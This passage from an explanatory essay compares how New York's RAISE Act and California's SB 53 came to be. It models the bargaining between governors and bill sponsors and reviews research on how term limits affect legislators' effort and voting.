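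| Largest penalties | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Dedicated state office | No | No | Yes, in the Department of Financial Services |

In her signing memorandum, Hochul said the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity," according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Sponsors and lawyers disagreed about how much of the bill survived. In the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), Gounardes's office said the law set "a new floor for AI safety." Lawyers writing in the New York Law Journal concluded that it did not go substantively further than California's. Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* called the final law "narrower and less punitive" than the June version. The table mostly supports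 the lawyers, but New York's 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, compared with California's 15 days, matters to a regulator trying to contain one.

After the signing, Hochul depended on the legislature to pass the amendments it had promised, because otherwise the stricter June text would have remained law. Gounardes introduced them as S8828 on January 8, 2026, and the Senate passed them 58 to 1 on January 28, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments* (2026). The Assembly followed on March 11, and Hochul signed them on March 27. Legislators keep such promises because the governor decides on hundreds of their bills every year and would not trust them again if they broke one. The amended law takes effect on January 1, 2027, so New York's developers did not yet have to comply as of December 5, 2026.

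### Who makes the last offer

The order of moves helps to explain why the two states ended up with such similar laws by different routes. Suppose again that bills are scored from 0 (no law) to 10 (the strictest). The sponsor wants a 10 and the governor wants a 4. For the governor, an 8 is as bad as no law, because both are 4 away from what she wants, so she would rather sign anything below 8 than veto it.

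In the California version, the legislature makes the last offer and the governor can only accept or refuse it. A sponsor who knew the governor's limit would pass a 7, and the governor would sign it. But Wiener had to guess the limit. If SB 1047 was a 9, Newsom preferred no law, and Wiener got a 0 when he could have had a 7. The next year he relied on the governor's experts to learn what was acceptable and aimed for a bill well within the limit.

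In the New York version, the legislature passes a bill at 7, and the governor says she will sign it only if the legislature promises to cut it to 4. The sponsors prefer a 4 to nothing, so they accept if they believe the threat. But she would rather sign the 7 than veto it, so her threat is partly a bluff. Sponsors who suspect this will hold out for a 5 or a 6, and the result should lie between the governor's ideal and the bill that passed. This resembles what happened in December 2025, although nobody knows whether Hochul would have vetoed the bill.

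The sponsors also had reasons to settle. Bores was running for Congress and could campaign on a signed law but not on a vetoed bill. Hochul had reason to settle too, since a veto would have looked like a concession to President Trump, who had issued an executive order against state AI laws eight days before she signed.

### What research on term limits finds

Because a sponsor's effort matters so much in these legislatures, it also matters whether legislators work less when they cannot run again. California limits its legislators to 12 years in total, and New York has no term limit.

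Term limits provide a cleaner test than retirement of how leaving office affects legislators' behavior. Members of Congress choose to retire, often because they are tired, ill, disillusioned or likely to lose, and any of these could change how they vote or how often they turn up. A term limit applies to everyone who serves long enough, whether or not any of these is true of them. Its date is also public years in advance, so researchers don't have to guess when a member decided to leave. One bias remains, because members who reach the limit have won several elections and may be more capable than those who lost earlier.

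Fouirnaies and Hall (2018), in *How Do Electoral Incentives Affect Legislator Behavior?*, dealt with this by measuring how each legislator's behavior changed in the final term. They collected roughly 780,000 bills and 16 million individual votes by about 6,000 legislators in 14 states with term limits. As in Schönenberger's study of narrow losers, they subtracted the change in a comparison group, here colleagues in the same chamber who could run again.

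| Measure | Typical level | Change in the final term |
|---|---|---|
| Floor votes missed | About 10% | +2.7 points |
| Bills sponsored | 27 | −1.3 to −1.6 |
| Committee work (3 points for chairing a committee, 2 for vice chair, 1 for membership) | 3.8 points | −0.3 |
| Interest groups' ratings of votes, from 0 to 100 | Varies | Mostly within 1 point |

Members in their final term did somewhat less work, but their voting positions on the left-right scale barely moved, and ratings by interest groups on subjects such as guns, taxes and abortion showed no pattern. The method could miss changes that cancel out, for instance if some Democrats moved left in their last term and others moved right.

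This comparison could make veterans seem to slacken, because colleagues who can still run again are newer and may improve quickly as they learn the job. Fouirnaies and Hall therefore also compared termed-out members with equally senior legislators in New York and Texas, which have no term limits, and found a larger drop. The drop was also larger in California and Oklahoma, whose limits stop a member from moving to the other chamber. It was largest among legislators who never ran for office again.

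Wright (2004), in *Do Term Limits Limit Representation?*, tested whether termed-out members stop voting as their districts would like. He used more than 41,000 roll calls from 1999 and 2000, covering all 99 state chambers and both houses of Congress, and measured each district's views by its presidential vote in 2000. If elections make legislators follow their districts, the link between a district's views and its member's votes should be weaker among members who cannot run again. It was weaker in 7 of the 22 term-limited chambers he could test, compared with about 11 expected by chance, and none of those 7 differences was statistically significant. The gap between the parties was wider among departing members in 13 of the 22 chambers, but the difference was statistically significant in only one.

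Wright concluded that elections work mainly by selection. Voters choose candidates who already share their views, and those candidates keep voting the same way once nobody can punish them. Schönenberger found that defeated members of Congress drift toward their party's core, which suggests that selection isn't the only way elections work, at least in competitive districts.

The two studies differ on attendance. Wright found no significant drop, but he compared different people in a single session, and a change of 2.7 points is easy to miss when members' attendance varies widely for other reasons. Fouirnaies and Hall compared the same people over time, which is a better way to detect such a change.

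Term limits may weaken party leaders slightly. *Lifetime Term Limits*, a study of key votes in four states, found that legislators in their last term defied party leaders more often on a limited number of bills, especially if they were Republicans. It found no such effect in California.

These effects would change few outcomes on the floor. If 20 of California's 80 Assembly members were in their final term and each missed 2.7 percent more votes, each roll call would lose about half a vote, and SB 1047 passed the Assembly with seven votes to spare. The loss of effort on bills and committees matters more where one party dominates, because members there have their influence through that work. Even so, a 6 percent fall in the number of bills a member sponsors is weak evidence of whether the member will push the one bill they care about most.

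### Whether Wiener and Bores fit the evidence

Wiener won his third four-year Senate term in November 2024, so he wrote SB 53 in the last term California allows him. He kept pursuing major legislation despite the term limit and an earlier veto that would have given him an excuse to move on. Within ten months of his reelection, the legislature had passed SB 53, one of the most important AI laws in the country.

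Wiener, however, was seeking another office. In October 2025, three weeks after Newsom signed SB 53, he announced a run for Congress in San Francisco, and in November Pelosi said she would not seek another term. Fouirnaies and Hall would expect a termed-out legislator who is seeking another office to keep working, because voters in the next race will look at the record. Research on term-limited members finds that those seeking another office stay loyal to their party on procedural votes, while those leaving politics skip more of these votes.

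SB 53 was milder than SB 1047, and the veto of the earlier bill explains the change better than Wiener's political ambition does. A candidate in a very liberal city had little to gain from going easy on AI companies, and he had been willing to annoy them in 2024 too, when he was about to stand for re-election.

Bores had no term limit. He gave up his Assembly seat to run for Congress and lost the primary in June 2026. That primary was still ahead of him when he and Gounardes negotiated with Hochul. The amended RAISE Act was already law by the time he lost and became a departing member with no race left to run.

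Neither Wiener's case nor Bores's shows what a legislator does about AI with no election ahead. Both fit the idea that ambition keeps sponsors working, but they also fit Wright's view that legislators pursue the causes that brought them to office. Wiener began working on frontier safety before his reelection, and Bores, a former computer engineer, was interested in the subject for reasons that had little to do with any campaign.

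Newsom's position comes closest to that of an official in a last term. He cannot run for governor again and leaves office in January 2027, but politicians and reporters have treated him as a likely presidential candidate for years. When he was deciding whether to sign SB 53, he had no more elections to win in California, but he had reasons to care what voters and donors in other states thought of how he handled California's largest industry.
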